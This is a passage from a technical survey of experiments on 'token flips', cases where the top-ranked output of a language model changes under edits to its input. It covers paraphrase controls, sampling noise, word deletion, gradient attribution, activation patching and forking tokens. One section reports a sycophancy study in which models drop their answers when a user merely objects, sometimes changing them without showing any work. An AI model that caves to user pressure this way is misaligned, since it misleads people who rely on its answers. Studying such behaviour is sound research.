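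The flip rate also depends on the kind of paraphrase. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used 26,850 questions and 92,856 paraphrases to test models that answer questions about chest X-rays. Replacing a word with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed 6% to 8% of yes-or-no answers. Restructuring the sentence changed 10% to 15%. Changing the way of asking about a finding, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", changed 25% to 35%. A target edit with a flip rate of 15% would therefore seem strong if the control were synonym replacement, but not if it were the last kind of paraphrase.

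Some of those flips may reflect a real difference in meaning. A faint shadow could be a sign of pneumonia without being pneumonia, so a question about "any sign of" pneumonia arguably warrants a yes on weaker evidence. Sadanandan and Behzadan had GPT-5-mini keep only paraphrases that should have the same answer for every X-ray. A model from another company agreed with its judgement on 458 of 500 pairs, so some pairs may still differ in meaning.

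The paper's overall flip rates ranged from about 3% to 37% across models, but it is unclear whether these are rates per question or per paraphrase. The text defines a flip rate as the share of questions where at least one paraphrase changes the answer, while the main table labels its rates as per paraphrase. For MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, the paper gives a flip rate on X-rays from a Spanish hospital as 13.1% in one place and 42.4% in another. Questions in that set had four paraphrases on average. If each paraphrase independently changed the answer 13.1% of the time, about 43% of questions would have at least one flip, so the lower figure may be the rate per paraphrase and the higher one the rate per question. An experimenter who tries several controls per prompt but only one target edit should therefore compare rates per edit.

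Yang and colleagues compare the paraphrase to a placebo and accept that the right choice of control depends on the task. Their main claim is that a targeted edit must be compared with something. They also point out that a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the test stricter, so a null result means only that the two edits were indistinguishable.

The experimenter can pick a lenient or a strict control, so it helps to choose the control before the run and to use more than one. With 20 matched paraphrases of the same prompt, for example, the experimenter can rank the target edit's shift among all 21. If the target edit were no different from a paraphrase, its shift would be the largest only one time in 21, or about 5%.

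### Differences between identical runs

When a program samples its tokens, two runs can differ even if their contexts are identical. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, calls the rate of such differences the stochastic floor. Kaplanski fed the output of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, back into its own context for 30 steps at a temperature of 0.8, and inserted extra text partway through some runs. A clustering program then grouped the final texts by similarity.

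In the main setting, which added each output to the end of the growing text, two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Inserting text from another run of the same kind raised this control rate to about 67%, so the insertion added at most about 32 percentage points. The raw rate passed 50% with only about 40 inserted tokens, but it overstates the insertion's effect unless it is compared with the control rate. Inserting off-topic text gave a rate of 22% to 26%, no higher than the control rate.

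Some of the runs that the inserted text redirected would have ended in different clusters anyway, so the 32 points are not the share of runs it redirected. The clusters also describe long passages, so the 35% can't serve as a floor for token flips or answer flips.

A token-flip experiment doesn't need sampling, so its only noise is numerical. In experiments that do sample, an effect can exceed the sampling noise and still be no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. In the MedPerturb reanalysis, Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and found effects above the sampling noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In only two of those 14 did the effect also exceed that of a paraphrase. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop.

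### Deleting a single line

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, use a different control to study whether models give in when a user disagrees with them. They replay a question, an earlier answer (usually the model's own) and a user's objection such as "I don't think your answer is right.", then ask the model to answer again. The control is the same conversation without the objection. They again count answer flips, and the effect of the objection is the share of answers that flip with it minus the share that flip without it. They ran 762,018 such replays on 11 commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

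The control matters more for some models than for others. On the longest arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers when asked again, while three other models changed at most 1.1%. Someone using only the raw flip rate would have attributed all of Haiku's changes to the user's objection.

Deleting a line also shortens the conversation, so this control doesn't show whether any extra sentence would have had the same effect. But on moral questions, adding an insult or a bare "Are you sure?" changed answers by only 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 13 for lines that stated the opposite opinion. Having an extra sentence therefore explains little of the larger effect.

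Two kinds of objection gave very different rankings of the models. The table shows four of them on the moral questions, in percentage points above the control:

| Model | User is "fairly confident" of the opposite view | "I don't think your answer is right." |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

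The rankings for lines of the same kind had average correlations of 0.82 and 0.88, but the correlation between the two kinds was about zero. That correlation rose to 0.65 when the model had to answer yes or no instead of writing a free reply. Part of this rise may have occurred because pressure made models say "no" more often, whatever the question. The user's wording and the answer format changed the rankings, not the subtraction of the control. A claim that one model is more sycophantic than another should therefore state the wording and answer format used.

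The effects were much larger on questions where the model was already undecided, which is the equivalent, for whole answers, of a near tie between tokens. Huang and Zhang had each model answer every moral question 21 times beforehand. Where at least four of those answers went against the majority, the user's opinion changed the model's answer about 40 percentage points more often than where all 21 agreed. Claude Sonnet 5's average effect was 91.7 points on its ten most evenly divided questions, compared with 25.5 points overall.

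For the three models most affected by opinions, questions to which the model had always given the same answer contributed about half of the total effect, because they made up at least 175 of the 240 questions. An average flip rate therefore depends on the mix of questions. If an edit flips 50% of near ties and 10% of other prompts, a test set with 10% near ties gives a flip rate of 14%, and one with 40% gives 26%. Reporting token flips separately for small and large baseline margins avoids this problem.

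A flip rate also counts corrections and mistakes in the same way. On arithmetic problems, the user's opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points, while it had the opposite effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, by 16.5 points. Sonnet often wrote out the calculation again before changing its answer, but Haiku usually changed its answer without showing any work.

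### Many positions from the same prompt

The paired test assumes that the prompts are independent. Under teacher forcing, an experimenter may test hundreds of positions in one text, but these are not independent because they share a topic, style and edit. One awkward edit can cause flips at many of them.

Suppose there are 100 prompts with 200 positions each, and flips within a prompt have a correlation of 0.05. The standard formula multiplies the variance of the flip rate by

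$$1 + (200-1)\times 0.05 = 10.95$$

The 20,000 positions then carry about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. For a flip rate of 5%, the standard error is about 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.15 if the experimenter ignores the correlation. The bootstrap accounts for the correlation if it resamples whole prompts rather than single positions. If the prompts come from a few templates, it should resample whole templates.

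When Huang and Zhang asked Claude Haiku 4.5 the same arithmetic questions again without any objection, it was 27.4 percentage points more likely to change an answer that went against its usual choice than one that matched it. Resampling individual problems gave a 95% interval of 18.4 to 36.7 points. A more cautious calculation, which treated the five problem lengths as only five observations, gave an interval of 1.3 to 62.4 points.

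They also corrected nine main tests with Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on. They had chosen those nine after a first look at the data, and they acknowledge that no such correction accounts for that choice. In a later round with 80 new moral questions and reworded lines, the models again ranked differently under the two kinds of objection. Choosing what to report after seeing the results is also a risk in a token-flip experiment that deletes each of 200 words in turn and reports the one with the most striking effect.

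### Edits that should cause flips

An experiment also needs an edit that should change the answer, to show that the test can detect a real effect. Yang and colleagues repeated the gender swap but asked "Is this patient male?". The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the 8B Llama model and 96% for the 70B one, far above the rate for a paraphrase. Making the patient one year older had almost no effect on the answer to the same question. These results show that the method detects very large effects, but they are weaker evidence that it detects small ones.

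Without such a check, a model can be mistaken for reliable because its flip rate is low, when in fact its answers don't depend on its input. On questions about whether an X-ray shows a particular finding, Sadanandan and Behzadan measured flip rates under paraphrase of 9.4% for MedGemma-27B and 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. When they replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image, the larger model gave the same answer 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one. Another patient's X-ray changed 19.6% of the larger model's answers and 30.8% of the smaller one's. Some unchanged answers will have been correct for both patients, but the larger model seems to be more consistent partly because it relies less on the image.

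Including many positions where only one token fits can be misleading in a similar way, because it lowers the flip rates of both edits and makes the difference between them look smaller.

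## Tracing a flip to words and to parts of the network

A flip rate well above the control rate shows that an edit matters, but the edit may change several words, and each word affects many parts of the network. An experimenter can delete words one at a time to find which ones cause a particular flip. To find which parts of the network contribute to it, the experimenter can copy activations from one run into the other and check whether the top-1 token changes.

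### Deleting one word at a time

Leave-one-out deletion removes a single word, runs the model again and compares the two predictions, then restores the word and moves on to the next one. Jiang and colleagues, whose deletion of "and" replaced "complete" with "significant", apply this to a model's chain of thought. For each word $W_t$ that the model wrote, they delete each earlier word of the reasoning in turn. They record the JS divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the deletion, and whether the top-1 token changed. The deleted word is a pivot word for $W_t$ if

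$$\hat{w}^{\text{full}} \neq \hat{w}^{\text{del}} \quad \text{and} \quad w_t \in \{\hat{w}^{\text{full}}, \hat{w}^{\text{del}}\}$$

where $\hat{w}^{\text{full}}$ and $\hat{w}^{\text{del}}$ are the top-1 tokens before and after the deletion, and $w_t$ is the first token of $W_t$. The second condition excludes flips between two tokens that the model didn't write. Under greedy decoding every flip meets this condition, so it matters only for sampled text.

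Nearby words don't always have the most influence. Jiang and colleagues plot the divergence for two predictions by Qwen-3.5-4B. Both curves have isolated spikes instead of declining smoothly with distance. The deleted "and" was 17 words before the word it affected.

A chain of 200 words contains 19,900 pairs of an earlier and a later word. Jiang and colleagues count a separate evaluation for each pair and call testing every pair impractical. But a language model makes a prediction at every position of its input in one pass, so running the chain with one word deleted gives the altered predictions at all later positions. About 200 passes would therefore cover all the pairs.

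### Asking the model which words mattered

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether models can recognise their own pivot words. They used two Qwen-3.5 models (4B and 9B) and two Gemma-3 models (12B and 27B), with 100 questions from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU. For each pivot word, they showed the same model the problem, the reasoning so far with the pivot word marked, and the next word. They then asked the model whether deleting the marked word would change the next word.

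Jiang and colleagues asked only about pivot words, so the correct answer was always yes. The Qwen models answered no in 31.3% to 79.7% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the Gemma models in 10.7% to 46.4%. The larger model in each family did no better overall. The researchers conclude that language models largely cannot identify which words steer their reasoning.

Gemma's lower denial rates may only mean that it says yes more readily, since a model that answered yes to every question would have a denial rate of zero even if it had no self-knowledge. To separate self-knowledge from a habit of saying yes, the experimenter would also have to ask about words whose deletion changes nothing.

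The question is also very hard, because predicting which deletions reverse a near tie like the one between "complete" and "significant" would require something close to running the model again. Jiang and colleagues don't break down the denial rates by margin, so it is unclear how many of the denied pivot words merely reversed a near tie.

Outside judges had similar trouble when Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and human annotators the same question on GSM8K. The outside judges' answers agreed with the models' own at a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 to 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa would have been 0 for an outside judge who correctly answered yes every time, so all of these judges must have wrongly answered no to some pivot words. The denials therefore look more like a reasonable guess, by any reader, that a word like "and" doesn't matter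 than like a failure of self-knowledge.

That guess is often right about meaning. Three of the paper's authors labelled 150 pivot words that Qwen-3.5-4B had denied, and rated 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning step. Each word received only one label, so agreement among the three can't be measured. The result supports the claim that words with little relevance can change the next token, which is weaker than the claim that the model cannot identify what steers its reasoning.

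### Suppressing a word without moving the others

Deleting a word shifts the position of every later token, so when Jiang and colleagues intervene on the model, they instead set the word's keys and values to zero. Each layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token in the prompt. The model uses the keys to compute how much attention later tokens give to each earlier token, and the values carry the information that the later tokens receive. Setting both to zero blocks the word's direct contribution without shifting any other token.

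When Jiang and colleagues set a word's vectors to zero, they remove less of its influence than deleting the word would. The word still takes up a share of the attention, and by then the later prompt tokens contain some information about it.

They try to improve answers with this suppression. The model first writes a full response. They then delete one word of the prompt at a time and measure how much the average log-probability per token of that same response changes. Starting with the most influential word, they ask the model whether the response depends on it, and stop at the first word for which the model answers no. They suppress that word and have the model write the response again. The table shows how this choice and several others affect GSM8K accuracy.

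| Suppressed word | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| Most influential | 44.2% | 67.9% |
| Random candidate | 73.5% | 84.2% |
| Most influential that the model judged necessary | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| Most influential that the model judged unnecessary | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| Least influential that the model judged unnecessary | 74.5% | 86.1% |

The most influential word is often a number that the problem needs, which probably explains the large drop in the second row. Across five benchmarks, suppressing the most influential "unnecessary" word raised average accuracy by 3.9 percentage points for Qwen-3.5-4B and by 1.1 to 1.5 points for the other three models. On GSM8K, the gain for Qwen-3.5-4B was 8.9 points with a single greedy run, as shown in the table, and 5.5 points with five sampled runs on 300 questions.

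The judgements are useful here, but the gain doesn't depend on self-knowledge. When GPT-5.6 or Gemini chose the word instead, Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy rose slightly further, to 82.7% and 83.0%. The question also included a hint that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try a more neutral wording.

It is also unclear whether the suppressed words had been distracting the model. Some of them, such as "sentences", "concise" and "short", came from the instructions and seem to be part of a request for a brief answer. Weakening that request could improve the model's arithmetic just by letting it write out more steps. Comparing the lengths of the responses would test this explanation.

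To check whether position shifts affect the ranking of words, Jiang and colleagues repeated the search with suppression instead of deletion. Both methods chose the same word on 90.3% of questions for Qwen-3.5-4B and 92.0% for Gemma-3-12B. This agreement suggests that position shifts do little to distort estimates of a word's average effect on a whole response. Position shifts could still cause individual flips, because an effect too small to change the average can reverse a near tie. To test a single pivot word, the experimenter can try both deleting and suppressing it to see whether each causes the flip.

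### What deletion misses

Deleting one word at a time fails when the context contains the same information twice. If a prompt mentions twice that Ruth opened her office in Lisbon, deleting either mention may change nothing, because the other remains. The experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Context-length probing avoids this by starting with only the last few words of the context and adding earlier words step by step. The top-1 token changes to "Lisbon" once the context includes the nearer mention, which shows how much recent context is enough for the prediction. Adding the earlier mention then changes little, so the method attributes the prediction to the nearer mention alone. Starting a shortened context in the middle of a sentence can also have side effects.

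Gradient methods don't remove anything. They calculate how sensitive the prediction is to a very small change in each token of the input. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, present a family of such methods. Let $x_t$ be the vector that represents input token $t$, and let $y$ be the model's final vector, which it compares with a fixed vector $w$ for each vocabulary token to get the logits. The influence of token $t$ is

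$$\text{Influence}_t = \left\| v^{\mathsf{T}} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\|$$

where $v$ is a direction that the experimenter chooses. The derivative describes how $y$ responds to a small change in $x_t$, and $v$ selects the part of that response that matters for the question.

Setting $v$ to the fixed vector of a single output token gives the influence of each input token on that output token's logit. In one prompt, Liu and colleagues traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". However, flips depend on differences between logits, so a single logit is a poor guide to them.

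A contrastive explanation is an account of why the model ranked token $a$ above token $b$. To get one, the experimenter can set $v = w_a - w_b$ in the formula above. Then $v^{\mathsf{T}} y = z_a - z_b$, so the influence score measures the effect on the gap between the two logits. In the example of the deleted "and", a word that supported "complete" and "significant" equally would get a score of zero. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show which of the two tokens a word favours.

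Two other choices of $v$ don't require the experimenter to name a token. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change in $y$ alters the whole distribution most, measured by KL divergence. It suits text with many reasonable continuations, such as a translation. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, so it measures each token's influence on the length of $y$. The length scales all the logits, as temperature does, so a word that changed only the length could alter the model's confidence but not cause a flip.

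One backward pass gives the scores for every input token without changing the sentence. On one example this took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for an ordinary run of the model. But the scores describe only very small changes, and deleting or replacing a word is a large change.

Liu and colleagues therefore tested the scores by replacing the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measuring the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. For Llama-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, a benchmark where the model predicts the last word of a passage, the combined score was -1.32 for Fisher Scope and -0.26 for randomly chosen tokens, where more negative is better. An older method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, scored -1.28. Gradients clearly help identify words that matter, but the new versions do so only slightly better than the older ones. They are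 probably most useful for choosing which words in a long text to test by deletion.

Gradient scores can also be high for the first few tokens regardless of their meaning, because models often give those positions a lot of attention. Liu and colleagues saw this in one of their examples. The same problem affects context-length probing, since each shortened context puts a different token first.

### Copying activations from one run to another

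Activation patching tests which parts of the network cause a flip. The experimenter runs the model on one context, called the donor, and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the other context, the recipient, replaces the activations at one site with the donor's, and lets the rest of the run continue. A site is usually one layer at one token position. Many experiments copy the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer takes as input and adds to.

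In the Lisbon experiment, the donor context contains "Ruth opened her office in Lisbon last year." and the recipient has "closed" instead of "opened". Copying the donor's vector into the recipient at the verb's position before the first layer is the same as changing the word. Copying the vector at the last position after the last layer reproduces the donor's prediction. The sites in between are more informative. If copying at the verb's position flips the prediction only in early layers, and copying at the last position flips it only in later layers, then the relevant information has moved from the verb's position to the last position. The two contexts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

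A patch may cause a flip, but recording only flips hides partial effects. Let $D$ be the logit of "Lisbon" minus that of "London", the recipient's top-1 token. The share of the difference that a patch transfers is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{recipient}}}{D_{\text{donor}} - D_{\text{recipient}}}$$

so $R$ is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it reproduces the donor's logit difference. Suppose two sites each contribute 3 logits and their effects add up:

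| Run | $D$ | $R$ | "Lisbon" ahead of "London"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | -4 | 0 | No |
| Patch at first site | -1 | 0.3 | No |
| Patch at second site | -1 | 0.3 | No |
| Patch at both sites | +2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Donor | +6 | 1 | Yes |

An experimenter who counted only flips would find no effect at either site alone. Counting only flips can also make a small effect look large. If "Lisbon" had trailed by only 0.2 in the recipient, a patch that moved the logit difference by 0.3 would have caused a flip, even though $R$ would be 0.05.

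The logit difference depends on only two tokens, so it means little if a patch disrupts the network so badly that both become very unlikely. $R$ is also unstable when the donor and recipient have nearly the same logit difference, because its denominator is close to zero. It is therefore best to report top-1 flips as well as $R$.

### Finding where a model applies a rule

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) used patching to study how models follow a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt gives the rule, eight examples and a new number. To answer, the model must test the condition and then choose the word that goes with the result. An ordinary pair of prompts can't separate these steps, because changing the number from 7 to 3 changes both the result of the test and the answer.

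They solved this with donors that use a swapped rule, in which high numbers give "cat" and low numbers give "dog". The recipient uses the standard rule and a high number, so its unpatched answer is "dog".

| Donor | Donor's own answer | Recipient's answer if the patch carries the condition | Recipient's answer if the patch carries the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, low number | cat | cat | cat |
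| Swapped rule, high number | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, low number | dog | cat | dog |

In the last row, the most striking case, the donor and the recipient both answer "dog" on their own. If the patch carries the information that the number is low, it should change the recipient's answer to "cat".

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying the last position's activations at layers 20 to 22 from a prompt with the swapped rule and a low number changed the answer in 97% to 100% of cases. Copying them from a prompt with the swapped rule and a high number never changed it. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, with the low-number prompt changing the answer in 0% of cases and the high-number prompt in 99%. The model apparently represents the result of the test first and the answer word just afterwards.

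Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B and in six languages, keeping the answer words in English. They set the passing criteria before the run. At a selected layer, the swapped rule with a low number had to cause flips at least 60% of the time, and the one with a high number at most 20%. Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 passed. Qwen3-8B in Tamil reached only 57% at the layer chosen by their selection rule, but it passed at a nearby layer.

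The null controls make it unlikely that the flips come from a general disruption of the network. In Gemma-3-4B, copying activations from an unrelated prompt with the same answer as the recipient caused flips about 4% of the time, and a random vector of matching size did so about 2% of the time. A flip counted only if "dog" and "cat" together had a probability of at least 30%, which excludes patches that wreck the prediction. A third token could still rank first under this rule, so a counted flip means that "dog" and "cat" changed order, not necessarily that the top-ranked token changed.

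It is less certain that the middle layers carry information about whether the condition is true, rather than the number itself. Copying at the number's position had its largest effect at layers 14 and 15 and no effect by layer 20, which suggests the model had finished using the digit there. But the model could have moved the digit to the last position by then. A donor with a different threshold would settle this, because 6 is a high number if the threshold is 5 and a low one if it is 7. Thavarasa and Sukumar mention such a test but did not run it.

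They also looked for a general mechanism that chooses the answer word. They trained a method to find a small set of directions in the activations that would switch "dog" and "cat" when patched. The directions worked on all 32 new prompts with the same words. On prompts with "fox" and "owl", they caused flips at most 1.3% of the time in all three models. In Gemma-3-4B, they also worked in Tamil and Chinese, where the answer words were still "dog" and "cat". The directions were specific to those two words, but testing them only on those words would have made them look like a general mechanism.

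Thavarasa and Sukumar kept only prompts where the model answered the recipient and all the donors correctly. This makes the patches easier to interpret, but the results describe how the models follow a simple rule when they succeed and may not explain their errors.

### Tracing paraphrase flips in a medical model

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, looked for the cause of flips in MedGemma-4B, the medical model whose answers about X-rays changed under paraphrase. They built FlipBank, a set of 158 pairs of questions in which the model answered yes to one wording and no to the other. They included only pairs that a separate language model rated as nearly identical in meaning and for which both answers were unambiguous.

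They changed one part of the vector instead of copying all of it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. The one they used has 16,384 features for layer 17, of which about 70 are active at any token. They compared the active features at the last token of each pair, and feature 3818 stood out.

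In their main example, the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No" was 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and -0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?". Feature 3818's activation rose from 0 on the first wording to 268 on the second. When they subtracted this rise from the paraphrase's activations, the logit difference rose to 2.0 and the answer returned to yes. This recovered 28% of the original shift of 9.375. Ten random features that had barely changed between the wordings recovered 8% on average.

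The flip back to yes is weak evidence here because "No" led by only 0.625 logits. The average random feature recovered 8%, or 0.75 logits, which was also enough to restore the answer. The difference between 28% and 8% recovery is more informative, although it comes from a single example.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report patches for all 158 pairs in *PSF-Med*. Removing the change in feature 3818 recovered 44.8% of the logit difference on average, with more than half recovered in 62 pairs and less than a quarter in 43. It fully reversed only 23 of the flips (15%), so counting reversed flips alone would miss most of the effect.

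As a control, they made the same change in 158 pairs whose answers had agreed, and the average logit difference changed by only 0.03. This is a weaker test than it seems, because in the LoRA paper feature 3818 changed by more than 10 units in only 3 of 30 such pairs, so most of them had almost nothing to subtract. A stricter control would subtract another feature that had changed by a similar amount. The five features with the largest changes in FlipBank each reduced the flip rate by 18% to 31%, so feature 3818, at 31%, is one of several contributors.

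The two papers also disagree about what the feature represents. *PSF-Med* describes it as a response to formal wording and reports a value of 0 to 50 for "Does this show X?". The LoRA paper reports a value of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and argues that the feature distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from those about ruling it out. Neither account fits all the examples. "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" both ask about presence, but the feature was 0 for the first and 268 for the second. "Is there evidence of mass?" is more formal than "Can you see a tumor?", but the feature was 0 for the first and 140 for the second. Patching can show that a direction in the activations affects the answer, but not what that direction represents.

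It also doesn't show where a repair would work best. Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned different groups of layers to make the model more consistent. Training layers 15 to 19, around the feature, reduced the average change in the logit difference between paraphrases from 1.87 to 0.38. Training layers 0 to 10 reduced it further, to 0.26.

### Why a collection of flips is a biased sample

FlipBank contains only pairs that flipped, so it can't show how often a change in feature 3818 leads to a flip. Suppose 50 of 1,000 paraphrases cause flips, and the feature changes in all 50. If it also changes in 10% of the other 950, as in the small control set, it changes in 145 pairs in total. Only about a third of those pairs would have flipped, even though the feature would look like a near-perfect predictor in FlipBank alone.

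Selecting pairs that flip also favours near ties, so a feature that moves the logit difference by 1 could explain many flips in the collection but barely affect answers to clearer questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan picked feature 3818 out of 16,384 partly for its large changes in FlipBank, so measuring its effect on the same pairs probably overstates its importance. Using half of the collection to choose the feature and the other half to test it would reduce this problem.

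Their best evidence comes from questions not selected for flipping. On 4,407 questions about X-rays from a Boston hospital, setting feature 3818 to zero for every question lowered the share with at least one flip from 15.6% to 10.8% and reduced accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Doing the same to another feature with similar average activation left the flip rate almost unchanged, at 15.4%. On 3,812 questions from the Spanish hospital, which played no part in building FlipBank, setting feature 3818 to zero lowered the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%. The feature clearly affects some flips outside the original collection, but most flips remained in both tests.

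To explain flips in general, an experimenter can patch a random sample of prompt pairs, whether or not they flipped, and report the change in logit difference for every pair. The raw change in logits is safer than $R$ for pairs with almost no difference to recover. Grouping the results by baseline margin shows whether patching a site has a large effect in general or only changes the top token when the top two were nearly tied.

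## From one changed token to a changed answer

A flip changes one token, but most people care about the whole reply. Under greedy decoding, an early flip can change all the text after it, yet the final answer may stay the same.

### After the first flip

Suppose the baseline run begins its reply with "The" and the run with the changed context begins with "It". Any later difference could come directly from the changed context or from the different first token, and comparing the finished replies won't show which.

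Tests that keep the prompt fixed show how much text a flip can change by itself. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports a test of three prompts, chosen by margin, in bfloat16 at batch sizes of 1 and 32. Rounding flipped a token within 4 to 14 steps in all three, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens ended up different. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a faster form of greedy decoding that checks four tokens at a time had diverged from the reference output on 32% of 150 prompts by the 64th token and on 60% by the 128th. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that switching between two 16-bit number formats changed the output on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

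The number of differing tokens is therefore a poor measure of an edit's effect. If an edited prompt gives a reply that differs at 100 positions, one flip may have caused the other 99 differences. Comparing position by position also exaggerates the difference, because one extra word near the start shifts every later word by one place. Counting insertions, deletions and substitutions, as Yang and colleagues did to measure their edits, handles this better.

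Teacher forcing removes the consequences of earlier flips. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) shows how much difference this makes when a model tries to reconstruct a text from a compressed form. Under teacher forcing, the errors were concentrated in the first few positions. When the model continued from its own output, those early errors kept the mismatch near 100% for the rest of the text.

Free generation shows what reply a user would get. Teacher forcing shows whether the edit still affects the prediction at a given position when the preceding reply is the same. Neither shows how much of a changed answer is due to the first flip. For that, the experimenter can combine each prompt with each opening token and let the model finish. Suppose an edit flips the first token from "The" to "It" on 100 prompts, with these numbers of correct answers:

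| | Reply starts with "The" | Reply starts with "It" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 80 | 79 |
| Altered prompt | 61 | 60 |

The edit reduces the number of correct answers by 20, but almost all of the loss remains when the altered run has to start with "The", so the flip was a side effect. If the top-right and bottom-left values were swapped, to 61 and 79 respectively, the opening token would account for nearly all of the loss.

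### Forking tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied how often changing a single token in a reply changes the outcome. They kept the prompt fixed and changed the reply, so their method shows the effect of a flip but doesn't test whether editing the prompt would cause one.

They began with a greedy reply from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each position they took up to ten of the most probable tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each one. A second model extracted the final answers. The distribution of answers at position $t$ is then

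$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the prompt and the reply so far, and $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of answers after token $w$. For example, suppose one token has a probability of 70% and leads to answer A 90% of the time, while another has 30% and leads to A 10% of the time. Before the choice, A has a probability of 66%. Once the model writes the first token, it has 90%.

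To find such jumps, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far the distribution at each position had moved from the one at the start of the reply. They fitted straight segments to this series, allowing sudden breaks between them, and used Bayesian statistics to estimate the number of breaks, called change points. The table shows the share of replies with at least one change point at 90% confidence.

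| Task | Replies with a change point |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| MMLU exam questions | 43% |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| AQuA, multiple-choice algebra | 30% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |

In one HotpotQA reply, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model named the wrong actress, Mia Sara. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Some tokens that changed the answer were less obvious. In a GSM8K reply to a question whose correct answer was 21, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was "by".

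Each task had only about 30 questions, so a figure of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 48%. Some change points are also trivial. In the last-letter task, many occurred where the model stated its answer, a point where the distribution is bound to collapse.

Change points were, if anything, slightly more common where the greedy token had a high probability, so a low probability was not a sign of one. A near tie between the top two tokens is easy to flip, but the flip won't necessarily change the answer.

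Bigelow and colleagues also calculated a survival rate, meant to be the chance of sampling a whole reply without any token that greatly shifts the probabilities of the answers. With two possible answers, their threshold amounts to a shift of about 42 percentage points. If $h_t$ is the total probability of such tokens at position $t$, the survival rate should be $\prod_t (1-h_t)$. (The paper prints $1-\prod_t h_t$, which would rise along the reply, while its plotted rates fall.) The averages ranged from .13 to .33, but a survival rate of .20 doesn't mean that 80% of sampled replies would have a different answer. The coin task had a rate of .20 even though GPT-3.5 was nearly certain of its answer throughout most of those replies. One likely reason is that the calculation follows the greedy reply to the end, whereas a sampled reply soon departs from it through changes of wording that don't affect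 the answer.

Thirty samples per token also leave a lot of noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 100 MMLU questions with two open models of 8 billion parameters, taking 200 samples for each candidate token. For the reasoning model, they resampled at each sentence instead of each token. Two independent estimates of the same distribution differed by a total variation distance of about 0.044. The noise shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so 30 samples would give about 0.11. With hundreds of samples, most of the apparent fluctuation from token to token disappeared and a few sharp forks remained. This supports the idea of forking tokens but suggests that most tokens matter less than they appeared to with 30 samples.

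An informal 2026 test on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, illustrates such a fork. The test used three hand-picked reasoning traces and resampled the continuation 20 times after each token. In one trace, the share of correct answers rose from about 30% to 80% once the model had written that something was "anterior and lateral to this muscle". The model had assigned the token "anterior" a probability of only 14%. With 20 samples, each percentage is uncertain by nearly 20 points either way, and hand-picked examples can't show how common such jumps are.

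### When the first token is not the answer

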